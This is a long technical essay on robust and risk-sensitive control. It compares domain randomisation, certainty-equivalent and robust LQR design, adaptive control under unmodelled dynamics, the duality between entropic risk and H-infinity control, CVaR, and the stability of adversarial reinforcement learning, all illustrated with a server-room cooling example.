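Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on robot learning, call domain randomisation "essentially, robust control". This is partly true for linear plants that run forever. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise any appreciable share of the sampled plants, so minimising the average also enforces stability on nearly all of them. But simulated runs are finite, so an unstable plant adds only a finite amount to the average. In a room with d = 0.7, the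 gain 0.618 makes the temperature diverge, yet the cost over the first 20 steps averages only about 45 per step. If one room in a hundred is like this, it contributes 0.45 to the average, and training may still select this gain if it lowers the cost in other rooms enough.

Choosing the distribution of model parameters is harder. In his lecture note *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Recht asks what it would mean to sample the friction of a surface, and which distribution would be right. He compares this averaging to dual control, which has minimised expected cost over uncertain parameters since the 1960s and also needs a good prior. One response is to let the simulator search for parameters that make the robot fail and train more on those, but that search reintroduces the adversary of minimax control.

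A designer also cannot randomise what the simulator lacks. The Stanford slides mention complex aerodynamics and tyre behaviour, which no parameter captures. In the server room, randomising d raises the gain, which makes the loop less tolerant of a two-step delay, just as the H-infinity design did. Experiments are needed to show how averaging compares with adversarial training on real tasks.

### Designing from an estimated model

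A designer who can experiment on the plant can reduce the uncertainty instead of designing for it. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), by Sarah Dean and colleagues, studied LQR for a linear plant with unknown coefficients. Their method estimates the coefficients from data, bounds the estimation error and designs a single robust controller for all plants within that bound. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), Mania, Tu and Recht asked what happens if the designer skips the robust step and treats the estimate as exact.

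Let ε now stand for the largest error in the estimated coefficients, and let the gap be the average cost of the controller minus the lowest cost possible for the true plant. In simplified form, the two results are

robust synthesis: gap ≤ C₁ ε

certainty equivalence: gap ≤ C₂ ε²

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the plant, and each bound holds only when ε is small enough. The error of an estimate from N experiments usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data cuts the robust bound to a tenth and the certainty-equivalence bound to a hundredth.

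The square arises because the cost is flat near its minimum. A small error in the model produces a proportionally small error in the gain, and a small error in the gain barely changes the cost. For the server room, the exact relation is

gap = (k − k*)² × (1 + p*) × V(k)

where k* is the best gain for the true plant, p* is the solution of the true plant's Riccati equation and V(k) is the variance of the temperature when the controller uses k. If the controller assumes a coefficient of 1 and the true one is 1.05, the gap is 0.006. For 1.1 it is 0.026 and for 1.2 it is 0.14, so doubling the error multiplies the gap by between four and about five. For 1.4 the gap is 1.18, more than eight times as large again. The factor V(k) explains the acceleration. It grows as the loop approaches instability and becomes infinite at 1.618, where the square law is useless.

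The result of Mania and colleagues therefore requires an estimate accurate enough for the certainty-equivalent controller to stabilise the true plant with a margin. No single error threshold works for every plant. Mania and colleagues give the example of a plant whose input has a tiny effect ε. An estimate that is wrong by only ε may put this effect at zero, which leaves no controller to calculate.

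The proven thresholds are also very strict. When the server room's true coefficient is 1, the theorem for robust synthesis allows errors up to 0.076, while the general theorem for certainty equivalence requires an error below 0.0009. The second limit is so low more because of the method of proof than because of the controller. If the designer knows the strength of the cooling, a certainty-equivalent controller stabilises this room for any estimate of the coefficient between 0 and 2, excluding 0. Still, Mania and colleagues accept that certainty equivalence needs a better model, and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. Earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues had shown the same pattern.

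Those experiments also suggest a compromise. Dean and colleagues tried one robust design that bounded the cost gap and another that only required stability for every plant within the error bound. The stability-only design did better when the model was accurate. Mania and colleagues explain that its constraint has no effect once the error is small, so the design returns the certainty-equivalent controller. An engineer can thus keep protection against instability without losing performance once the data have made that protection unnecessary.

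Mania and colleagues extend their theorem to LQG. They argue that this doesn't contradict Doyle's example of an optimal controller with almost no margin, because their bounds depend on the particular plant, whereas Doyle showed that no single margin holds for all LQG problems. For a fragile plant like his, the theorem applies only if the model is extremely accurate.

Fujinami and colleagues have since removed much of the apparent advantage in speed by proving that the gap of a robust controller can also shrink in proportion to 1/N. The slower rate therefore came from the earlier method and its analysis, not from robustness itself. Their robust controller minimises the largest gap over a confidence region for the parameters, rather than the more usual largest cost. Its bound can still be larger by a constant factor. If only one of ten unknown parameters affects the cost, the robust bound is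 ten times as large, but if all ten matter equally, the bounds agree up to universal constants.

Fujinami and colleagues also prove that domain randomisation matches the rate of certainty equivalence if the designer samples models uniformly from the confidence region. As data accumulate, the region shrinks around the estimate and the averaged design approaches the certainty-equivalent one. With little data, robust control has the advantage because it can stabilise the plant from a coarse estimate. They conjecture that domain randomisation needs more data than robust control, but less than certainty equivalence, before its guarantee holds. Their simulations support this, but the data requirement they can prove for domain randomisation is stricter than the one for certainty equivalence.

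### Learning while the controller runs

A controller can also keep improving its model during operation, but controlling well may produce data that lack the information it needs. Suppose that the server room always uses u = −0.618 x, and the temperature error shrinks to 38% of its value at each step. This is consistent with a room that holds its heat and a cooler that works. It is equally consistent with a room that loses 62% of its excess heat unaided at each step and a cooler that does nothing. More data collected under the same rule can't distinguish the two models. A designer who believed the second would switch the cooling off, and if the first were correct, the temperature would drift without limit.

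The usual remedy is to add small random changes to the commands. Mania and colleagues show that if these changes gradually fade, the total excess cost of certainty equivalence over T steps grows roughly as √T. An earlier analysis of the robust method gave T^(2/3). For a million steps, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the theorem assumes that the true plant is linear and that the designer's model has the right number of states.

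Engineers had already learned how much depends on such assumptions. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when those facts are slightly wrong. In its main example, the designer assumes a plant with one state, but the real plant has two more states, both well damped and about 15 times as fast. Most engineers would leave such states out of a model.

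The controllers Rohrs and colleagues studied adjust each parameter by multiplying the tracking error by another measured signal and adding up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a non-zero average, so the sum grows without limit, even if the sine wave is tiny. They identified two ways this growth destabilises the loop. At a frequency where the plant's response lags by half a cycle, the feedback reinforces the wave until the loop becomes unstable. At other frequencies, the parameters drift slowly to values that no longer stabilise the plant.

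In one simulation the controller had a constant target of 2, and a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 disturbed the measured output. At 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the lag reaches half a cycle, the loop became unstable fairly quickly. At 8 radians per second the output seemed to settle, but one parameter kept drifting until the loop failed several hundred seconds later. A constant disturbance caused the same drift and failure, but took longer. Halving the disturbance roughly quadruples the time to failure but doesn't prevent it. A fixed linear controller doesn't fail this way.

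An earlier report with the same title, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence because instability was highly probable. The milder 1985 version limits the warning to the algorithms as published and suggests keeping a known stable controller as a backup.

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, replied in the same journal issue that the trouble came from the experiment's constant target, and summed up his reply as "don't fit a model to bad data". A constant signal provides enough information to identify one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so they could drift together along a curve of equally good values. A target that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both. If the designer can't choose the target, the controller can monitor how informative the signal is,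 add perturbations of its own, or stop adapting.

His explanation accounts convincingly for the drift, and it shows that learning need not cause the instability. Rohrs and colleagues accept part of it but warn that informative signals don't always solve the problem, because fast ones can also excite the missing dynamics. The extra information has to come at low frequencies, where the model is good, and be strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. The designer therefore still needs to know roughly where the model fails, which robust control also requires. In the same year, Rohrs, Gunter Stein and Åström wrote a report together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

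### How accurate a model has to be

Improving the model everywhere is rarely possible, and it may not help. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht writes that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be. He mentions a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did as well as a more detailed one. But two plants that behave almost identically on their own can behave very differently under feedback control. "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", he writes, and adds that designers usually can't know those places in advance.

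In the notes for his 2026 course, Recht criticises both fields. *Maximum Principles* (2026) describes how machine-learning classes reduce control to writing down a model and a goal and running a standard optimiser. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he objects that most problems with many steps can't be optimised exactly, and that imperfect measurements make exact optimisation even harder. A designer who runs an approximate optimiser doesn't know which problem the optimiser has solved. Recht also criticises the expectation in machine learning that systems will become more robust as they become more capable.

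He is just as critical of control theory. He accepts that optimal control is a convenient way to tune many controller settings at once, but thinks it gives a false sense of rigour. Robust control addresses the fragility of optimal control, but it requires a lot of computation and is conceptually difficult. Few universities teach it, and he isn't sure that Berkeley, where he works, ever does.

In his account, people dislike robust control because it produces conservative policies, and they prefer to write a few tests, pass them and ship. Its advocates reply that a policy can learn quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the real world, and that tests that vary each error separately can miss a dangerous combination.

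Recht says that in practice engineers deploy the policy, find out what went wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. He remarks, with some irony, that this has worked well so far. Each round requires a real-world failure, so the method suits a laboratory robot better than an aircraft.

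## Whether risk aversion and robustness to model error are the same

In the server room, two different calculations gave the same gain of 0.758. The H-infinity game with γ = 2 includes an opponent who adds heat, and it assigns no probability to that heat. Minimising entropic risk with θ = 0.125 involves no opponent and takes the model's probabilities as correct. The gains agree exactly because of an identity between entropic risk and a worst case over probability distributions. The identity holds only under certain conditions, and some of the model errors that engineers worry about most do not meet them.

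### Entropic risk as a worst case

Let p be the nominal distribution of outcomes and q any other distribution. The relative entropy of q from p is

D(q, p) = Σ q log(q / p)

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any weight to an outcome that has probability zero under p. Now define a tilted distribution q*, which multiplies each nominal probability by exp(θ × cost) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

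q* = p exp(θ C) / E[exp(θ C)]

Putting q* in place of p in the definition and expanding the logarithm gives

D(q, q*) = D(q, p) − θ E_q[C] + log E[exp(θ C)]

where E_q is the average under q. The left side can't be negative, so

(1/θ) log E[exp(θ C)] ≥ E_q[C] − (1/θ) D(q, p)

for every q, with equality when q = q*. Entropic risk is therefore the largest expected cost that an opponent can cause by changing the probabilities, after paying a charge of 1/θ per unit of relative entropy.

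The bet from the earlier sections, which costs 10 with probability 0.1, shows the opponent's trade-off at θ = 0.1.

| Probability of losing 10 under q | Expected cost | Charge D/θ | Expected cost less charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (nominal) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 0.232 (tilted) | 2.32 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.11 | −0.11 |

The largest value in the last column is 1.59, the entropic risk that the previous section calculated directly. With θ = 0.5, the penalty per unit of relative entropy is a fifth as large, and the opponent raises the chance of a loss to 0.94. The identity also explains why the bet that loses 1,000 with probability 0.001 had an entropic risk of 931 at θ = 0.1. Raising that probability to nearly 1 takes a relative entropy of log 1000, or 6.9, so the opponent's penalty is only 69 against a loss of 1,000.

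For engineering, the useful form of the inequality is

E_q[C] ≤ entropic risk under p + (1/θ) D(q, p)

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, treat p as the design model and q as the true plant. The left side is then the expected cost of the real system, and the designer can calculate the first term on the right without knowing that system. If the true chance of losing the bet is 0.15, the relative entropy is 0.012 and the bound is 1.71, compared with a true expected cost of 1.5. Noorani and colleagues use the same inequality to limit the probability of bad outcomes. Translated from rewards to costs, their result limits the chance of a cost of at least 10 to a tenth of the bound, which is 0.17 here, compared with a true chance of 0.15.

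A policy with low entropic risk is guaranteed to have low expected loss under any model close enough to the nominal one, even if the designer chose the criterion only to avoid large losses.

### A charge for distortion or a limit on it

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adopted the same mathematics for decision makers who distrust their own models. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the exponential form of their preferences to the control theorists Jacobson and Whittle. In another QuantEcon lecture, *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, the decision maker forecasts with probabilities that he has deliberately skewed against himself. The lecture also interprets the same decision rules in terms of risk-sensitive preferences. The economists' θ is the penalty on departures from the model and corresponds to 1/θ in control, so in economics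 a large θ means great trust in the model, while in control it means great caution.

Hansen and Sargent also use a constraint version, in which the opponent pays nothing but has to keep the relative entropy below a limit r. The two versions are linked by

max over q with D(q, p) ≤ r of E_q[C] = min over θ > 0 of [ entropic risk at θ + r/θ ]

For the bet, r = 0.073 lets the opponent raise the chance of a loss to at most 0.232, as θ = 0.1 did, so the two versions guard against the same worst case in this one problem.

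The penalty and constraint versions give different results when the problem changes. If the loss doubles to 20, an opponent who faces a penalty for distorting the model distorts it more, raising the chance of a loss to 0.45, while an opponent with a fixed limit keeps it at 0.232. The constraint version therefore satisfies the doubling property that entropic risk fails, and it is a coherent measure. It is also closer to what an engineer usually means by an uncertainty set, because the plausible errors in a model don't depend on how much is at stake. The penalty version is easier to use over many steps because its penalty rate is the same at every step, whereas a limit on the whole future requires tracking how much of it the opponent has used.

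### Exponential cost and the H-infinity controller

Control engineers usually write the criterion with θ/2 in the exponent, as (2/θ) log E[exp((θ/2) C)]. In that notation, the values 0.125 and 0.25 from the previous section become 0.25 and 0.5. Let the random heat w in the server room be Gaussian with variance s², and suppose that the risk-adjusted cost from the next step onwards is P times the square of the temperature, plus a constant. If z = x + u is the temperature before the random heat arrives, the controller has to average exp((θ/2) P (z + w)²) over w. Combined with the Gaussian density, the exponent is

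(θ/2) [ P (z + w)² − w² / (θ s²) ]

If θ s² P is below 1, the bracket is an upside-down parabola in w with a single peak. The integral of the exponential of such a parabola equals its value at the peak times a constant that depends only on how sharply the parabola curves, and not on z. The controller can therefore replace the average over w by the worst w:

P x² = min over u, max over w of [ x² + u² − w² / (θ s²) + P (x + u + w)² ]

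This is the H-infinity game from the section on control engineering, with

1/γ² = θ s²

With s² = 1 and θ = 0.25, γ is 2 and the gain is 0.758. The controller guards against the tilted distribution, under which the random heat has a mean of 0.19 degrees for each degree by which the room is too warm. This mean equals the disturbance that the opponent chose in the game. The variance of the heat also rises, from 1 to 1.78, but this does not affect the best action.

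P rises with θ s², and at θ s² = 1/2, P = 2 and θ s² P = 1, so the parabola has no peak. This is Whittle's neurotic breakdown, and it occurs at γ = √2, the smallest γ that any controller for this room can guarantee. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* give the breakdown condition for plants with many states. They also show that extra caution reduces variability less and less before breakdown. In their example, raising θ from 0 to 1.25 cuts the standard deviation of the cost by 8% and raises the mean by 5%. Raising θ from 0 to 2 cuts the standard deviation by only 10% and raises the mean by 20%.

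The exponential cost can also be finite for one controller and infinite for another. Zhang, Hu and Başar restate Glover and Doyle's result that a linear controller has a finite exponential cost exactly when it stabilises the plant and its H-infinity norm, measured from noise scaled to unit variance, is below 1/√θ. Minimising exponential cost therefore imposes an H-infinity bound. The LQR controller in the server room amplifies disturbances by a factor of up to 1.90, so its exponential cost is infinite once θ s² exceeds 0.276, even though its expected cost is the lowest possible.

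This equivalence took some years to emerge. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) found that the best controller depends on the noise covariance, unlike in LQR, and also solves a deterministic game. Jacobson concluded that certainty equivalence fails. Whittle's *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* showed that a modified form survives. The controller can still replace the random disturbance with a single value, but it uses the worst value, after subtracting a penalty for its size, instead of the mean. Whittle called the imaginary player who picks this value the "phantom other", a name also used in the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023).

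Glover and Doyle (1988) connected this work to H-infinity control in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*. Their companion article, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), describes every controller that meets a given bound γ. Among these, the controller that minimises long-run exponential cost is also the one that maximises a certain entropy integral. In the server-room example, this controller uses the gain that the game's equation gives.

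### How much protection the room gets

The duality turns the equivalence into a bound for the noisy room. If the real room adds extra heat v at some step, on top of the usual noise, the relative entropy grows by v²/(2s²). Multiplying by the charge, which is 2/θ in this notation, gives γ²v². With γ = 2 and s² = 1, the entropic risk per step is 2.32, so

average cost ≤ 2.32 + 4 × average of v²

This is the H-infinity inequality with a constant added for the noise. If the error is a wrong coefficient, so that v = d x, then the average of v² is proportional to the cost, and solving the inequality for the cost gives the third column below.

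| Error d | Average cost with the LQR gain | Bound for gain 0.758 | Average cost with gain 0.758 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 6.22 | 6.34 | 3.50 |
| 0.7 | grows without limit | none | 13.9 |

The bound stops applying at d = 0.63, although the room stays stable up to d = 0.758. The bound is loose, but the designer can calculate it without knowing d. The risk-averse gain performs much better than LQR once the error is substantial.

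Dupuis and colleagues prove a general version for continuous-time plants, including nonlinear ones. Suppose the exponential cost is finite at some γ, and the squared error in the drift (the predictable part of the plant's motion) is at most a constant plus A times the squared state. Then the average squared state of the true plant is finite if γ²A is below 1. They also prove a stochastic small-gain theorem, in which two noisy systems in a loop remain stable if the product of their γ values is below 1. The classical theorem assumed disturbances of finite energy, so it doesn't cover noise that never stops.

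For nonlinear plants, the controller no longer matches the game exactly, because the step from average to peak relied on Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The two match again in the limit where the noise shrinks and θ grows in proportion. James (1994) studied this limit for controllers that observe only part of the state, and showed that shrinking the risk aversion instead recovers ordinary expected cost. The duality bound holds without either limit.

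Petersen, James and Dupuis applied the constraint version to LQG in the same year as their small-gain theorem. In their setup, an opponent may choose any noise distribution within a relative-entropy limit, and the designer finds the minimax controller by solving a risk-sensitive problem. This is one way to fix the fragility in Doyle's LQG example, because the design now accounts for the uncertainty.

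### One step at a time or over the whole run

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a designer can apply the risk measure afresh at every step. Zhang, Hu and Li prove that this risk-sensitive MDP has the same values and the same optimal policy as their soft robust MDP, in which an adversary can change the transition probabilities but incurs a penalty for doing so. The risk measure must be convex but need not be coherent, so the result covers entropic risk, which is convex but not coherent. Each convex risk measure has a matching penalty, which for entropic risk is relative entropy divided by θ.

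Earlier equivalence results for the nested measures of Ruszczyński generally needed an uncertainty set that changes with the policy, which is an odd way to describe ignorance about a plant. Zhang, Hu and Li avoid this by averaging over the policy's random choice of action and applying the risk measure only to the plant's response. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. They also multiply by the discount after applying the risk measure, so risk aversion doesn't fade with time, whereas it does when the discount is inside the exponential.

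The theorem explains why, in the coarse server room, heavy cooling was optimal under the robust Bellman equation but light cooling was optimal under entropic risk for every θ. A single θ sets the same penalty on nature for distorting the probabilities of either action, although the engineer had far fewer trials of light cooling. With θ = 0.2 for light cooling and 0.04 for heavy cooling, heavy cooling also has the lower entropic risk, at 5.11 against 5.47. The equivalence allows a different risk measure for each state and action, but the designer has to set θ according to the number of trials, because the nominal probabilities don't contain that number.

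CVaR can be interpreted in terms of model error in two ways, depending on whether the designer applies it at each step or once to the whole run. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) report that Osogami (2012) suggested an equivalence between applying a coherent risk measure at each step and solving a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. Chow and colleagues proved a counterpart for CVaR of the total cost. In their result, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors of its choice, but the product of those factors along any possible run cannot exceed 1/α. The largest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR.

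Making the bet twice in a row at α = 0.1 shows the difference. If the adversary has one budget for the whole run, it can use its factor of 10 to make the first loss certain. The second bet then keeps its nominal odds, so the expected total loss is 10 + 1 = 11, which is the CVaR of the total. If the budget renews at each step, the adversary can make both losses certain, and the total is 20. Chow and colleagues regard the single budget as much less conservative, because under it the worst can't happen every time.

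That helps against occasional bad luck but is a weakness against a persistent error. Suppose the engineer believes the daily chance of losing 10 is 0.1, but it is really 0.15. The engineer's probability for a run of losses is too low by a factor of 1.5 for each day. With α = 0.2, the product of these daily factors may not exceed 5, but four straight days of losses bring it to 5.06. Over 100 days, the CVaR is about 144 and the true expected cost is 150. Over 10,000 days, the CVaR is about 10,420 and the true expected cost is 15,000. As the number of days grows, chance averages out and CVaR per day approaches the nominal mean, so the protection against a persistent error disappears.

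Applying CVaR at each step does cover this error, but it gives 500 for 100 days. Entropic risk falls in between. The relative entropy of a whole run is the sum of the average relative entropies of its steps, so the penalty for a steady error grows at the same rate as the cost. At θ = 0.1 the bound is 1.71 per day however long the run lasts, or 171 for 100 days. Entropic risk is therefore the better of the two measures to apply to a long run when the parameters are wrong, because that error is present every day.

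### An error in computing the best CVaR policy

Chow and colleagues' theorem about model error concerns a fixed policy. They also proposed a way to find the best policy, which many later methods copied. It adds the current CVaR fraction to the state. At each step, the adversary changes the transition probabilities, the fraction changes to reflect the adversary's remaining budget, and the controller picks the best action for the new state and fraction.

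In 2023 Jia Lin Hau and colleagues showed that this method can give a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the possible fractions. This happens because a controller has to commit to a policy before the adversary chooses its distortion, but the step-by-step method lets the controller choose its next action after seeing how much budget the adversary has left. That can make the problem look easier than it is.

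A small change to the fan example from the previous section is enough to show this. The fan fails with probability 0.2. After a failure the controller can repair it for 3 or carry on and accept the bet. If the fan works, the controller now pays 1 for upkeep. With α = 0.2, the two policies have these values:

- Carrying on costs 10 with probability 0.02, 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The worst fifth of outcomes averages 1.9.
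- Repairing costs 3 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. The worst fifth averages 3.

The best achievable CVaR is thus 1.9, and choosing between the two at random doesn't lower it. In the step-by-step method, the adversary does best by raising the chance of failure to 1/3. At the adversary's remaining budget, the repair and the bet both have a CVaR of 3, so the method gives a total of 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67, which no policy achieves. The two actions therefore tie after a failure, and a controller that breaks the tie by repairing ends up with a CVaR of 3.

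The most damaging distortion is different for each policy. If the policy is to carry on, the adversary lowers the chance of failure to 0.1 and makes every failure end in a loss. If the policy is to repair, it makes failure certain. The method allows the adversary only one distortion for both policies. The equality between CVaR and worst-case expected cost still holds, since it concerns one policy at a time. The method of Bäuerle and Ott, which tracks past costs against a fixed threshold, also remains valid, because it minimises over both the threshold and the policy, and the order of two minimisations doesn't matter.

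### Errors that reweighting can't reach

All of these equivalences let the adversary change only the probabilities of outcomes that the nominal model already allows. If the model gives an outcome probability zero, multiplying by exp(θ × cost) leaves it at zero. Suppose 400 trials of the server room's pump contain no failure and the engineer sets the chance of failure to zero. No value of θ or α will then make the controller prepare for a failure. A robust MDP that builds its set from the likelihood of the data does better, because the same 95% test that gave the ranges for light and heavy cooling still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.5%. At that rate, 400 trials without a failure would not be very surprising.

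Dupuis and colleagues point out that in continuous time, risk-averse control gives no protection against a wrong noise intensity. Watching a path continuously would reveal its intensity exactly, so two models with different intensities have no typical paths in common, and the relative entropy between them is infinite. In the server room, which is modeled in discrete time, doubling the variance adds a relative entropy of only 0.153 per step. With θ = 0.25, the bound rises from 2.32 to 3.54, which is above the true cost of 3.35. But if the controller samples the room a hundred times as often, the same error adds a hundred times as much relative entropy over the same period. The relative entropy from an error in the drift hardly depends on the sampling rate.

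Dupuis and colleagues suggest changing the design model, for example so that its noise switches at random between a low and a high intensity. The adversary can then hold the noise at either intensity for a finite penalty, and the guarantee covers both. They describe this as the simplest possible example and do not claim it is the best choice of model.

A noise-free model raises the opposite difficulty, because risk aversion has no effect there. If a policy always has the same cost C, exp(θ C) is constant and the entropic risk is C for every θ. In the server room with θ = 0.25, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 lowers the gain from 0.758 to 0.619, almost exactly the LQR gain. The H-infinity game with γ = 2 still gives 0.758, because its opponent doesn't depend on the noise. But less noise doesn't make the coefficient d any more likely to be right. A roboticist who trains with exponential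 cost in a nearly deterministic simulator may therefore mistake an ordinary policy for a robust one.

Raising θ as the noise falls, so that θ s² stays the same, restores the protection. This works less well when some parts of the system are noisier than others. Suppose a plant has two rooms, with noise variances of 1 and 0.01. The adversary's penalty for each squared degree of extra heat is then a hundred times as large in the second room. The controller is therefore more cautious about the noisier room, even if its model of the other room is worse. Adding fictitious noise where the model is doubtful corrects this, much as Doyle suggested for LQG.

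Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, prove under a similar condition that minimising entropic risk is the same as bringing the distribution of the plant's paths as close as possible to a reference distribution that favours low-cost paths. They measure closeness with the Rényi divergence, which includes relative entropy as a limiting case. The theorem requires the noise and the control to act on the plant through the same channels. It also fixes the penalty on control effort, which must be higher where there is less noise. These are strong restrictions, and the result concerns how to compute risk-sensitive policies, not tolerance of model error.

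The identity between risk-averse and H-infinity control covers delays, because a late cooling command has the same effect as an unusual sequence of disturbances, which Gaussian noise could in principle produce. But this gives little protection against delays, because the risk-averse controller has the same gain as the H-infinity controller and is just as vulnerable to a two-step delay.

So a risk-averse learner is well protected if the model contains the right events but gives them the wrong probabilities, or if a parameter is moderately wrong in a part of the plant that the model treats as noisy. The designer has to put other errors into the simulator before risk aversion can protect against them. For example, if all runs would otherwise cost the same, and one simulated room in a hundred has a two-step delay that adds 100 to the cost of a run, the expected cost rises by only 1. The CVaR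 at α = 0.05 rises by 20, so a learner that minimizes CVaR has a much stronger reason to lower its gain than one that minimizes expected cost.

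## Whether worst-case controllers can be learned

An H-infinity guarantee holds for the controller that solves the game against the disturbance. A learner starts from a different controller and changes it step by step, so the intermediate controllers may be unsafe, and the process may never reach the solution. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) examines both problems for linear plants with quadratic costs, where the solution is known. It uses the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues with exact gradients for both players, so noisy data cannot explain any failure.

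In their set-up, the controller's action and the adversary's disturbance are both proportional to the state, and the adversary pays for the energy of its disturbance. The server room is the simplest case. Let k be the controller's gain, and suppose the adversary adds l degrees of heat for each degree by which the room is too warm. If the room starts one degree too warm, the total payoff of the game is

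(1 + k² − γ² l²) / (1 − (1 − k + l)²)

provided that 1 − k + l lies between −1 and 1, so that the temperature dies away. The controller changes k to lower this number, and the adversary changes l to raise it.

### How alternating updates destabilise the loop

Suppose γ = 1.5 and training starts from the LQR gain of 0.618, which keeps the room stable when there is no adversary. The adversary has no finite best reply to this gain, as the section on worst-case training showed. Even if the adversary takes small gradient steps, l climbs from 0 towards 0.618, where the temperature stops shrinking and the payoff becomes infinite. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a plant that multiplies its state by 2.7 at each step. Their starting controller reduces this factor to 0.63, but the adversary makes the loop unstable even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

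The starting gain therefore has to provide what they call robust stability, meaning that the loop is stable and amplifies disturbances by a factor of less than γ. With γ = 2, gains between 0.577 and 1.214 meet this condition in the server room, whereas any gain between 0 and 2 keeps the loop stable.

Even from a robustly stable start, learning can fail if each player trains for too long against a fixed opponent. With γ = 2 and k = 1.21, for example, the controller overcools, so one degree too warm becomes 0.21 degrees too cold. The adversary's best reply is to make the swing larger by removing another 0.61 degrees, so l = −0.61. If the adversary is then held fixed while the controller improves, the payoff subtracts 4 × 0.61², or about 1.50, for the adversary's action per squared degree of temperature error, and adds only 1 for the error itself. The controller can therefore lower the payoff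 by keeping the room away from its target. Its gain falls past zero towards −0.61, at which point it heats a warm room exactly as fast as the adversary cools it. If the adversary then disappeared, the temperature error would grow by 61% at every step.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their own example, again with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. The failure occurs because the controller's problem against a fixed adversary may have no finite solution, even though the game has one.

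These examples show that alternating training has no general guarantee of stability, even in a plant with a single state variable. They don't apply directly to the robots of Pinto and colleagues. There the adversary had a limit on its force instead of a penalty on its energy, and simulated runs were finite, so the payoff could not become infinite.

### Updating the adversary after every step

Zhang and colleagues repair the scheme with two nested loops:

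1. Start from a robustly stable controller.
2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary, starting from no disturbance, until it reaches its best reply.
3. Take one limited step to improve the controller against that reply.
4. Go back to step 2.

The controller cannot exploit an outdated adversary. If the steps are short enough, every controller along the way is provably robustly stable, and the method provably converges to the solution of the game at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of controller updates. In the server room, if the gain starts again from 1.21 and each step is the largest that the proof allows, the gain moves to 0.92, 0.78 and 0.759, and then settles at the solution, 0.758.

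Training the adversary to convergence before every controller update takes a lot of computation. In their simulations, a single adversary update per controller update also worked if the start was robustly stable, and updating both players at once usually worked. However, some variants with several adversary updates per controller update failed even from a robustly stable start. They have no proof for these variants and say it is unclear exactly which starting conditions the variants need.

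To find a suitable start, they take any stabilising controller and reduce its H-infinity norm directly. The learner slightly increases and decreases each entry of the gain, measures the norm both times and moves the entry in the direction that lowers the norm. In the server room with γ = 1.5, this would raise the gain from 0.618 until it passed 0.894, where the amplification falls below 1.5. The procedure worked in their simulations, but they leave its theoretical guarantees to future work.

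A learner that can measure the H-infinity norm and bring it below γ already has a controller with the required tolerance of model error. This measurement guarantees the tolerance, so the purpose of training against the adversary is then to lower the controller's worst-case cost.

### Why lowering the cost isn't enough

In LQR, a learner that keeps lowering its cost is almost automatically safe, because the cost rises to infinity as the gain approaches the edge of the stable range. In earlier work on linear control with an H-infinity bound, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) point out that the robust problem lacks this property. The server room with γ = 2 shows the difference.

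| Gain k | LQR cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | none |
| 0.57 | 1.63 | none |
| 0.58 | 1.62 | 2.19 |
| 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| 1.21 | 2.58 | 2.98 |
| 1.22 | 2.61 | none |
| 1.99 | 249 | none |

"None" means that the adversary can raise the payoff without limit. The worst-case cost reaches only 2.31 at the lower edge of the robustly stable range before it ceases to exist. A learner that moves from 1.21 to 0.58 lowers its worst-case cost from 2.98 to 2.19 but ends up 0.003 from the edge, and it cannot tell this from the falling cost. Another step of the same length in the same direction would take the controller out of the range.

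An ordinary gradient step can also overshoot, because the worst-case cost becomes infinitely steep at the edge even though its value stays finite. At k = 0.58 the slope is about −21, so a step size of 0.05 would move the gain to 1.64, beyond the upper edge. At k = 0.9 the same step size would move it by only 0.06.

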